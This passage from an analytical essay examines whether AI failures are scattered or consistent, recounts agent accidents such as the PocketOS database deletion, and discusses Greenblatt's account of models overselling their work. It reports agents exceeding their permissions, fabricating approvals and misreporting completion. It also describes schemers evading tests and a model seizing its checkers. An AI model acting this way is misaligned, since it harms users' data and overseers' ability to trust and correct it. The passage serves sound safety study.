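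This rules out the simplest version of the objection, since both groups faced the same questions. Short attempts tended to pass or fail the same unit tests each time, while long attempts spread a similar number of failures over more tests. But this doesn't prove that thinking for longer *causes* scatter. One critic suggested that a short chain of plausible reasoning may reach only one or two of the available answers, while a longer chain could justify any of them, which would be a fact about the question. A model might also think for longer on attempts where it is already confused.

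When the team deliberately raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, errors instead became slightly less scattered for every model except Sonnet 4. The team suspects that models with larger budgets backtrack more and correct more of their own mistakes. So a developer can't expect to make a model more consistent just by cutting its thinking short.

Agents have more opportunities to diverge than models that answer a single question. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) describe agents that start from identical states but call different tools or follow different strategies, and the differences compound over time. Hägele and colleagues similarly explain their own result by saying that variance builds up along a sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and that an agent in the real world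 often can't undo what it has done.

### Do larger models fail more erratically?

The evidence is mixed for the hot mess theory's bolder prediction about intelligence itself. On MMLU, errors on easy questions became less scattered as Qwen3 models grew. On the hardest questions, the scattered share of errors stayed level or rose, though the team calls this trend noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate across all question groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard ones. The scattered share on the hardest questions also rose in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3.

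The original abstract emphasized that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM called this selective, because in most of the experiments on size, coherence stayed the same or improved. With Gemma 3, for example, errors became less scattered in four of five question groups and only slightly more scattered in the fifth. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the balance depends on how you weigh the experiments, and that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of the three main settings.

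Those two settings are the survey and the synthetic optimizer, which seem to me the weakest evidence of the three.

The survey records opinions, but in the optimizer experiment, larger models did reduce bias faster than variance. The team interprets this as models learning the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a different goal. They stopped short of the lowest point because they could no longer follow the path.

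The scatter in that experiment is also unusual because the team measured it across different starting points, with no randomness in the models' output. A model that started twice from the same point would make exactly the same error. The result therefore concerns sensitivity to circumstances, and is little evidence of whether a large commercial model would answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

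In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". They describe as their most robust finding that errors are more incoherent on longer tasks. Because people give more capable models longer tasks, failures could become more scattered in practice even if model size itself has no effect.

### What averaging can remove

If errors are scattered, combining several attempts should help, because misses in different directions partly cancel. When E attempts are independent, the variance of their average is the original variance divided by E, while the bias stays the same:

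error of the average = bias² + variance / E

Suppose the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 3. A single attempt has a total error of 4 and an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging four attempts reduces the error to 1.75, and averaging 32 reduces it to about 1.09. Less than a tenth of the remaining error comes from variance, so averaging more attempts can reduce it only slightly.

Hägele and colleagues tested this with 320 attempts by o4-mini at each GPQA question. They averaged the probabilities in groups of E attempts, with E up to 32, and the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as the theory predicts. They point out that averaging is impractical for many agents, which can't undo their actions and try again. Averaging also doesn't reduce errors that all the attempts share, and the same problem arises when people use several models to review each other's work.

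Taking the most common answer, instead of averaging probabilities, can even make things worse. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, express the condition as a "truth margin":

Δ = p − κ(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of a right answer and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong one. More votes make the right answer more likely to win if Δ is positive, and the most popular wrong answer more likely to win if Δ is negative. A model that is right 40% of the time has a margin Δ of 0.10 when half of its wrong answers are the same, but −0.14 when 90% are.

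In their tests, when most of the 20 attempts were wrong, the wrong attempts tended to give the same answer. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning. When Qwen3-8B gave a wrong answer without reasoning, it gave the same wrong answer after full reasoning in 26% to 62% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

### Does reasoning scatter errors or concentrate them?

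This seems to contradict Hägele and colleagues, and a more controlled experiment adds to the apparent conflict. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) took two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On the hard science questions, for example, the rate rose from 0.61 to 0.74 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The rate also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model repeatedly got wrong both with and without reasoning.

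The findings differ partly because Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning. Althoubi cites earlier work in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied again. So a moderate amount of reasoning could make errors more consistent, even if a very long chain scatters them.

The two measures also differ in scope: Althoubi's covers only the wrong answers, whereas error-incoherence also counts switching between right and wrong. If a model is right six times in ten on a four-option question, its error-incoherence, calculated from squared differences between probabilities, is 0.60 when its wrong answers are all the same and 0.73 when they are spread evenly over the other three options. Even identical mistakes count as mostly scattered here, because the model usually gets the question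 right.

Failures can also cluster on particular questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varied the values in problem templates from nearly solved benchmarks and found that failures concentrated on a small set of values. Taking more samples filtered out accidental errors and made the pattern clearer. The models in its examples are fairly small, and the problems are much simpler than an hour of software work. The results still show that a model can be nearly perfect on average and repeatedly fail on the same few inputs.

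### Is this really incoherence?

RobertM argues that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost exactly 1, even though it rarely makes a significant error. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as highly coherent. He asks why a high score should reassure anyone that a capable model won't pursue goals that conflict with human interests.

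Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model. But he thinks the excellent model with scattered errors would leave us much better off than one with consistent errors, because any unintended goal it pursued would be less likely to persist across copies or over time. He makes an exception for goals that people trained into the model directly.

That reply works if the AI's goal varies from one attempt to the next. It is weaker if the goal stays fixed and only the success of each attempt varies, since a burglar who gets into one house in ten still wants to get into all of them. The measure uses only outcomes, so it can't distinguish these cases.

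One of the paper's authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The same author agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for a hastily written blog post. The revised versions use the term "error-incoherence", with the clarification that it describes the composition of the errors, not their number.

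They still disagree about why we should expect scatter. The paper argues that a language model is naturally a dynamical system, which moves from state to state, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems pursue a fixed goal. RobertM answers, quoting a reply he got from Claude, that an equally small fraction produce grammatical English, yet training produces them. He adds that AI companies *are* working very hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein agrees about grammatical English but says it supports the paper's argument, because developers have to work for every such property. He thinks the companies' efforts reduce the total error without favoring either kind, so we can't infer from them whether the remaining failures will be scattered or consistent.

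### Other reasons for changing answers

According to *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), a perfectly coherent model may also vary its answers, either because a question is ambiguous and the model interprets it differently on different attempts, or because the model is indifferent between the options. In an earlier experiment, models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

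Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that leave little room for either explanation. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They then calculated the entropy of the split:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of replies in group k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions, which is 1 if every reply is compatible and 2 if the replies divide evenly between two incompatible views.

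Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Fable, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions got the same position in all 20 replies. This is the most direct evidence here about current systems, and it suggests some of the incoherence in earlier studies came from unclear or unimportant questions. Graham and colleagues also reanalyzed the raw data behind *The Hot Mess of AI* and found that most conventional measures of consistency moved in the opposite direction with model size.

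They don't claim that frontier models are coherent. They designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, and it covers only single replies, so it does little to challenge the result about long chains of actions. A model could give the same sensible answer about deleting files 20 times and still delete the wrong ones three hours into a job.

The test did find incoherence in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. This narrow training multiplied the effective number of positions by roughly 1.1 to 2.3. One model, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Another, which earlier work described as adopting the persona of Hitler, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked about itself. Some of the worst results may reflect general damage, because the two least coherent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a school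 mathematics test. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored coherence in the politically slanted models that the team tried it on. These cases are a reason to be cautious about using narrowly trained models as stand-ins for a coherent schemer.

Scattered errors can also have several causes at once. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, separates agents that lose track of an important instruction, agents that fail to look for information they need, and agents that understand the situation but weigh it badly. It proposes checking which failures disappear when the instruction is repeated just before the decision, or when the agent has an explicit way to ask for more information. The post predicts that lost instructions cause most of the scatter in long tasks, which would make much of what looks like erratic judgment closer to forgetfulness,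 but it reports no test of this.

### When the training goal is wrong

Hägele and colleagues give an important reason why the future might look less like a hot mess. They divide the bias into two parts:

bias = bias from missing the training goal + bias in the training goal itself

As a model improves, it gets closer to whatever its training rewards, so the variance and the first part of the bias shrink. But if developers rewarded the wrong thing, the second part remains. Suppose a weak model has a variance of 4 and misses its training goal by 2, and that goal is off by 1 in the same direction. The total error is (2 + 1)² + 4 = 13, of which 31% comes from variance. If a better model cuts the variance to 0.04 and the miss to 0.2, the total error falls to (0.2 + 1)² + 0.04 = 1.48, of which less than 3% comes from variance.

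The better model makes much smaller errors overall, but nearly all of them are in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, because the right answers and unit tests closely matched what they wanted. In real training the match is often looser, especially for work that calls for judgment. They conclude that research on badly specified goals and on models that exploit flaws in their rewards deserves relatively more attention.

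### What the measure can reveal about scheming

RobertM complained that the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. One commenter reasoned that a system with strong abilities and the wrong goal should know which action best serves that goal and take it every time, unless acting at random works better. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against such a system. The same commenter thought the paper's results were extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI, which seems fair.

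A careful schemer, however, wouldn't act every time. Suppose an agent deliberately leaves a security flaw in one run out of 50, and a unit test catches it. The test passes 98% of the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.98, the same as if the agent had slipped at random at that rate. A schemer that behaves perfectly whenever it suspects it is being tested contributes no error. RobertM similarly said that deceptive schemers could look "incoherent" but friendly during the measurement. An agent trying to evade inspectors might also have reason to randomize its behavior, as in games where predictable players lose.

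The measure bears more directly on whether a system could carry out a long plan. If a second attempt would often fix the failures that occur in long work, those failures should hurt a covert plan that allows only one attempt. This gives the weak-schemer claim some support. But a plan's success depends on how often the system makes errors, regardless of what share of them is scattered. A model whose errors are all scattered could still complete most of its plans if it made very few errors.

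To tell whether scattered failures come from a scheming AI, researchers would have to look at what the failures accomplish. A hundred different, rare bugs would look almost entirely scattered in unit tests. If they all weakened the same monitoring system, they would look much more like a plan.

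## How weak judgment leads to erratic harm

An AI agent can do serious damage without planning to. In a typical accident, it misreads its surroundings or the limits of its task and is too confident to check or ask. It then uses its skill and access to act immediately, and nobody can undo the result.

Multiplying the chances of these steps by the size of the loss gives a rough expected loss per task:

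expected loss = m × u × a × L

Here m is the chance that the agent misreads the situation in a dangerous way, u is the chance that it then acts without checking, a is the chance that it successfully carries out the action, and L is the irreversible loss.

High skill raises a. Suppose a clumsy agent misreads the situation in 2 tasks out of 1,000, acts without checking half of those times, and gets the command to work one time in ten. It causes 1 accident per 10,000 tasks. A skilled agent that misreads the situation half as often and skips checking at the same rate, but gets the command to work nine times in ten, causes 4.5 accidents per 10,000 tasks. These numbers are invented, but an agent can improve in judgment and still become more dangerous in this way. Skill may also raise L, since people give better agents access to more valuable systems.

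Skill could also prevent accidents, because a capable agent can often find out in seconds whether a database is live, but it has to see a reason to look. If a check takes 5 minutes and a wrongful deletion would destroy 200 hours of work, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 2,400 (5 minutes out of 12,000). An agent that is 99% sure should therefore still check. One that habitually treats "almost certainly fine" as good enough can cause an accident without being wildly overconfident.

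### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. To do so, it looked for an API token, which lets a program act on someone's account, and found one in an unrelated file. A single command to PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, then took nine seconds to delete the live data and the backups stored with it.

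The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied only the model. A different company makes Cursor and is responsible for the guardrails it advertises, so a failure of those guardrails is separate from a failure of the model. Some press accounts confuse the two companies. For example, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) says that Cursor "is operated by Anthropic".

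Railway has confirmed the main events. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

The reason it did so is less certain. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. A short news item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, advised readers to treat the details cautiously because some came from the chatbot itself. A model asked to explain a mistake will usually produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it describes what led to the action.

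The agent quoted two rules in its reply, which Crane treats as a confession that it broke every rule it had. If the agent's account is right, it plainly broke the first, an instruction never to guess. The second forbade destructive *git* commands, which act on the version history of code, so a request to Railway didn't literally break it. A sensible engineer would see that the rule's purpose covers deleting a database, but the agent saw this only afterward.

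Much of the damage came from choices people had made earlier. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete volumes. He says every such token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its API (the interface that programs use) deleted volumes immediately. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on the company's support forum.

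Crane published his account about 30 hours after the deletion. By then he had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. His customers had a very bad weekend, but Railway later recovered all the data, so the lasting loss was much smaller than Crane had feared. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters. It has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

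A narrower token would have stopped the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have made it easy to reverse. But the agent could also have prevented it by asking first, and weak permissions don't explain why it responded to a credential mismatch by deleting anything. The mistake came from the model's judgment, and the permissions and backups affected how much damage it did.

### Later accidents

In July, Claude Opus 5 wiped the database of a developer's website within ten minutes, according to a Reddit post described by Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The article's Russian title quotes the agent admitting that it had destroyed the database. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands by itself. The agent ran a command that compares database structures, and named the live database as the "shadow"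 database, a scratch copy that the tool clears before it starts. This reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared completely because the outdated files the tool used to rebuild the database didn't include them. The developer could recover most of the information from backups and other sources.

Another Reddit user said in September that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the post has since disappeared, so this remains one person's allegation. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives a technical cause in its title. A junction is a link that makes a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another one, so a program that empties one folder can delete files elsewhere.

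It isn't clear that an AI agent caused the accident reported in October. Unnamed sources told the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished season of a television competition weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TV4, which commissioned the show, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead, and the program director blamed a failed backup system. The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the whole season again. The agent and human error could both have contributed, since somebody would have had to give the agent permission to delete the files.

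The technical details and the agent's next actions both vary a lot. Abdelwahab thinks agents tend to keep going after a mistake and sometimes make things worse. But the July agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer without being asked.

Agents repeatedly treat valuable things as disposable. In another case, Opus 5 mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Some of this pattern comes from selective reporting, because people don't post on Reddit when an agent correctly deletes a temporary folder.

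Anthropic's investigation of incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations provides better evidence because it didn't depend on which users chose to complain. Anthropic found that Claude was inclined to ignore or misread signs that its actions were reaching the real internet. It also found "recklessness", which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. It considered these cases more serious than those in its earlier system cards.

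### Rates in the system cards

Developers now try to measure such behavior before they release a model. In Anthropic's test of destructive actions on production systems, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 (the model that deleted the PocketOS database) 8.2%, and Claude Mythos Preview 0.8%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card.

Yet Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview posed the greatest alignment risk of any Claude model, even though it was the best aligned on every measure the company reported. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* quotes Anthropic's explanation, which refers to "rare, but when they occur, extremely capable and reckless behaviors". Mythos Preview's failure rate was a tenth of Opus 4.6's, but if people gave it ten times as many tasks on live systems, it would cause just as many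 accidents, and each might be worse.

OpenAI has tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. The rates below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The confirmation policy is an instruction telling the model when it must get the user's approval.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
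|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the confirmation policy** | | | | |
| Any misaligned outcome | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Destructive action | 2.4% | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| **With the confirmation policy** | | | | |
| Any misaligned outcome | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Destructive action | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

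The policy made a large difference to the older models, which suggests that many of their failures came from not knowing when to ask. A written rule can partly replace judgment here if the people who receive the requests read them. The tests are deliberately hard, so the rates are much higher than users should expect in ordinary work.

For a more realistic estimate, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the last turn, with another model simulating the software tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged neither model for acting as part of a broader misaligned plan. Milder problems, such as overstated confidence, were far more common, at 13.62%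 for Astra and 19.46% for Sol.

OpenAI attributes misaligned behavior in coding mainly to overeagerness and to a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. An experiment by the UK's AI Security Institute fits this explanation. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

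In a sample of the runs most likely to go wrong, Astra considered the task's scope every time and still often went beyond it, so forgetting the limits doesn't explain these attacks well. Astra also frequently considered, correctly, that the environment might be a simulation, so it might have behaved better on the real internet. But that isn't safe to count on, because in Anthropic's incidents Claude misread evidence that the internet was real.

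Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs) inside the company, the model worked around a restriction to achieve some version of what the user wanted. In one case, a check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the model supplied a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic lists "somewhat harmless but erratic behaviors" separately, at less than 0.001%. Once, when the model was supposed to count alerts that no human had answered, it claimed that a user with an invented name had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count.

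Erratic behavior of this kind seems to be rarer than overreach in pursuit of the task, and Anthropic traced some of the overreach to training. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, which rewarded it for guessing passwords or, in extreme cases, creating new keys. In a follow-up test, all of Anthropic's production models tried to obtain credentials in every run. The company removed the faulty tasks from future training. The PocketOS agent's search for a token looks similar, but nobody has shown that it had the same cause. At OpenAI, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, even though its overall rate was lower.

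Misreading a situation doesn't seem to explain all such accidents. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Looking more carefully would help an agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy, but not one that recognizes a boundary and crosses it anyway, because that agent is giving too much weight to finishing the task.

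Newer models are generally both more skilled and less destructive on these measures. Anthropic reported substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions from Claude Opus 4.8 than from Opus 4.7. This counts against a simple version of the erratic-harm claim, that accidents become more frequent as skill grows. But developers can train against failures they already test for, so these gains are weaker evidence about mistakes nobody has thought to test for.

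### Can agents predict their own failures?

An agent that knew when it was likely to fail could stop and ask at the right moments. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this with 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks require changes to about four files on average. One agent attempted each task, and other agents running the same model estimated the chance of success:

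P(IS) = P(an agent running model M succeeds on task t | information I)

IS stands for "I succeed". Some estimators saw only the task and the existing code, some saw the work in progress, and some saw the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). They could read files but not run tests.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
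| Average prediction, 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Average prediction, 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Average prediction, 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Average prediction, finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |

After seeing the finished patch, the estimators were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points. Before the work began, Gemini's average predicted chance of success was 99%. Across all models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or more, while only 11% of predictions for successful attempts put it below 30%.

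The middle rows show the agents' confidence falling as the work went on, but it fell by almost as much when the attempt was going to succeed as when it was going to fail, so the drop is little evidence that they noticed trouble. Three-quarters of the way through, Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic and could hardly tell attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Kaddour and colleagues measure this ability with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Opus 4.5 scored 0.52 at that point, and guessing gives 0.5. An agent with this kind of doubt would interrupt its user often without preventing many failures.

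Seeing the patch also tended to make the estimates worse at distinguishing successes from failures. In one task, an agent that had seen only the problem gave a 45% chance of success and correctly identified the main risk. An agent that saw the plausible-looking patch gave 82%, and the patch failed. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC for estimates made before the work than for those made after it, though with 100 tasks none of these differences was statistically significant.

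Telling the estimators to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, and a simple statistical correction worked better. For Gemini and Opus, it lowered confidence more for bad patches than for good ones, but the difference was again not significant. A user with a record of past predictions can adjust for steady overconfidence, but the adjustment doesn't reveal which attempts will fail.

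Asking a different model may not help much either. For 87% of tasks, all three models agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would pass, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Kaddour and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues that also found models were systematically overconfident when predicting their own success on coding tasks. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports a different failure in data analysis. A supervising agent estimated how many of 100 repeats of an analysis, with slightly different but reasonable choices, would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results when the data contained a real effect, and only 0.18 when there was none. Most of its estimates fell between 30 and 70, so it hedged when it should have been more definite.

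These studies don't measure whether an agent can tell that an action is dangerous. An agent could be very bad at predicting whether its patch will pass hidden tests and still know that it should check before deleting a database. The ban on running tests also removed the most obvious way to find out whether a patch works. Still, the results undermine one safeguard, letting an agent proceed alone whenever it says it is confident.

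It is unclear whether newer models are better calibrated, meaning that their stated chances of being right are closer to how often they are right. The three models in the coding study date from around the start of 2026, and the later system cards offer only indirect evidence. OpenAI found fewer cases of concealed uncertainty with Astra than with Sol. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1) was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task. But it declined to answer fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. None of these measures compares an agent's stated chance of success with its record.

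### Accidents without a denominator

Incident reports can reveal how an accident happened and which safeguards were missing, but not how often agents fail, because nobody reports the runs in which nothing went wrong. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. The failure rate would be about 1 in 5,300 if these came from a million runs, or about 1 in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. Cyera also sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

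The count of accidents is unreliable too. A company may hide an embarrassing deletion, and a user may blame an agent for their own mistake. Claude appears in most of the cases described here, but this could be because many developers let it run commands on their machines. The reports also don't show how often human engineers with the same access delete the wrong database.

A reassuring system card can be accurate even if the model causes an accident early on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, reported "no new concerning alignment properties", and the story of the wiped website appeared six days later. If a model causes an accident in 1 task out of 10,000, most tests will miss it, but 100,000 tasks will produce about ten accidents.

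Even where developers publish a denominator, their rates are hard to compare. OpenAI counts tasks, but looks only at the last turn of each. Anthropic counts completions, and a long task can contain hundreds of them. If each completion independently had a 0.01% chance of a serious overreach, a task with 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of at least one. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit and its cases cluster in particular situations, so the real rate per task is probably lower, but the published numbers don't show by how much.

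Even when a test finds no failures in n independent runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A system with no failures in 1,000 runs could therefore still have a true rate of about 3 failures per 1,000. This bound applies only to situations like those in the test, which is why OpenAI warns that Astra's failure-free results on some tests don't establish that it will respect every restriction elsewhere.

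## Consistent misconduct without a long-term plan

An AI system can repeatedly misbehave in the same direction without a secret goal that outlasts the task. It may have learned that work which looks successful earns reward. Its misconduct is too regular to fit the erratic-harm claim. Under the weak-schemer claim, such a system would lack foresight, but it can do damage without foresight.

### Looking finished

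Ryan Greenblatt named this tendency apparent-success-seeking in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He found that agents oversold their work, played down problems, took shortcuts without making this clear, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw cheating well over half the time. These problems occurred mostly on work that was large, difficult or hard for a program to check.

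In one case Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure some code so that users could interrupt it while it ran. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It didn't add a way to interrupt anything, and it did no testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered hadn't changed, and the model presented the old code as a way to preserve compatibility. When he asked whether it had done the conversion, it said that it hadn't.

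Greenblatt often found that models admitted this kind of problem quickly. Another agent set up some new computers with a script that printed errors, and reported that the job was done. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines, and it turned out that the agent already knew. A schemer would be unlikely to give up its secret the first time it was asked directly. But the admissions also suggest that the models had the relevant information and left it out, which is harder to excuse as a lack of ability.

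### Habits from training

Greenblatt blames reinforcement learning on work that is hard to grade. A little arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to work that looks complete and 0 if it notices a gap. Doing the hardest part properly costs the model c points on average, because it takes longer and might visibly fail. If the grader notices a gap with probability q, then

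expected reward for skipping the hard part = 1 − q

expected reward for doing it = 1 − c

The model scores higher by skipping whenever q is less than c. On an easy task, c might be 0.02 and q might be 0.1, so the model does better by finishing. On a hard task with the same grader, c might be 0.2, and skipping then earns 0.9 points instead of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but large tasks raise c and poor checks lower q, so both would make the problem worse.

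A model trained this way could pick up many separate habits, such as leaving out whatever is most likely to fail visibly, or writing only tests that are sure to pass. Greenblatt calls the result a "kludge" of motivations. He doubts the model is deliberately pursuing one overall aim, and thinks most of the behavior comes from something closer to subconscious drives and motivated reasoning.

Some of what Greenblatt saw looks more like habit than strategy. Opus 4.5 often declared a job finished just before it ran out of context, the amount of text it can work with at once. He suspects that training penalized long attempts or cut them off. The model also made up time limits to justify stopping. When he required it to state that it had completed a checklist before it could exit, it sometimes said so without having completed it.

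The evidence is mostly his experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, along with impressions from other people. He uses AI in an unusual way, often leaving agents to run for a long time on very hard projects, and expects that people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming see much less misconduct. He also admits to "psychologizing". In many of his examples, it isn't clear whether the model had bad motives or just wasn't capable enough.

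His account falls between two others. In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one commenter said that current AIs neither scheme nor actively model the training process to get high reward. A less charitable reader could say that the models *are* trying to do whatever training would have rewarded, and that they do it by writing convincing reports. All three accounts predict much the same overselling on familiar tasks, but they differ on new situations. A loose set of habits might no longer produce consistent behavior there, while a model with a single aim would find a new way to look successful.

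### From overselling to takeover

Greenblatt thinks this kind of misconduct would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it, even though it doesn't begin with a plan to seize power. One route follows Christiano's argument about tampering with business code: developers may try to fix the problem by training models on real customers' work, and the models may learn to hide their shortcuts for longer instead of giving them up. In the extreme case, a capable enough model might take control of the systems that check its work, and of the people who run them, because that is the most reliable way to keep looking successful.

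Companies could also end up favoring schemers by getting rid of visible sloppiness. When they choose between training methods, they prefer those that produce well-behaved models. A schemer would pass this filter because it would cheat in training but behave well with customers, although Greenblatt notes that other kinds of model would pass too.

He also mentions that a model's motives might grow more ambitious while it is in use, that a model might help someone else gain power in return for reward, and that careless safety work by AIs could leave people unprepared for later systems. He doesn't give a probability for any of these.

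Some features of such systems could make them safer than schemers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses models that pursue reward, success or something similar. Giving these models most of what they pursue would take few resources, so they have less reason to take power. Each may also pursue only its own current task, which would make them less likely to collude. People would probably notice their early misbehavior, though it might never look bad enough to make anyone much more careful.

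### The forecast and the evidence since

In April, Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behavior would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for future models as his own were for Opus 4.6, so a newer model that handles his old tasks honestly would not be enough to prove him right. He thought it very likely that similar problems would persist where even experts disagree about whether work is good. He expects a future he calls "Slopolis", in which highly capable AIs do careless work and make it look good.

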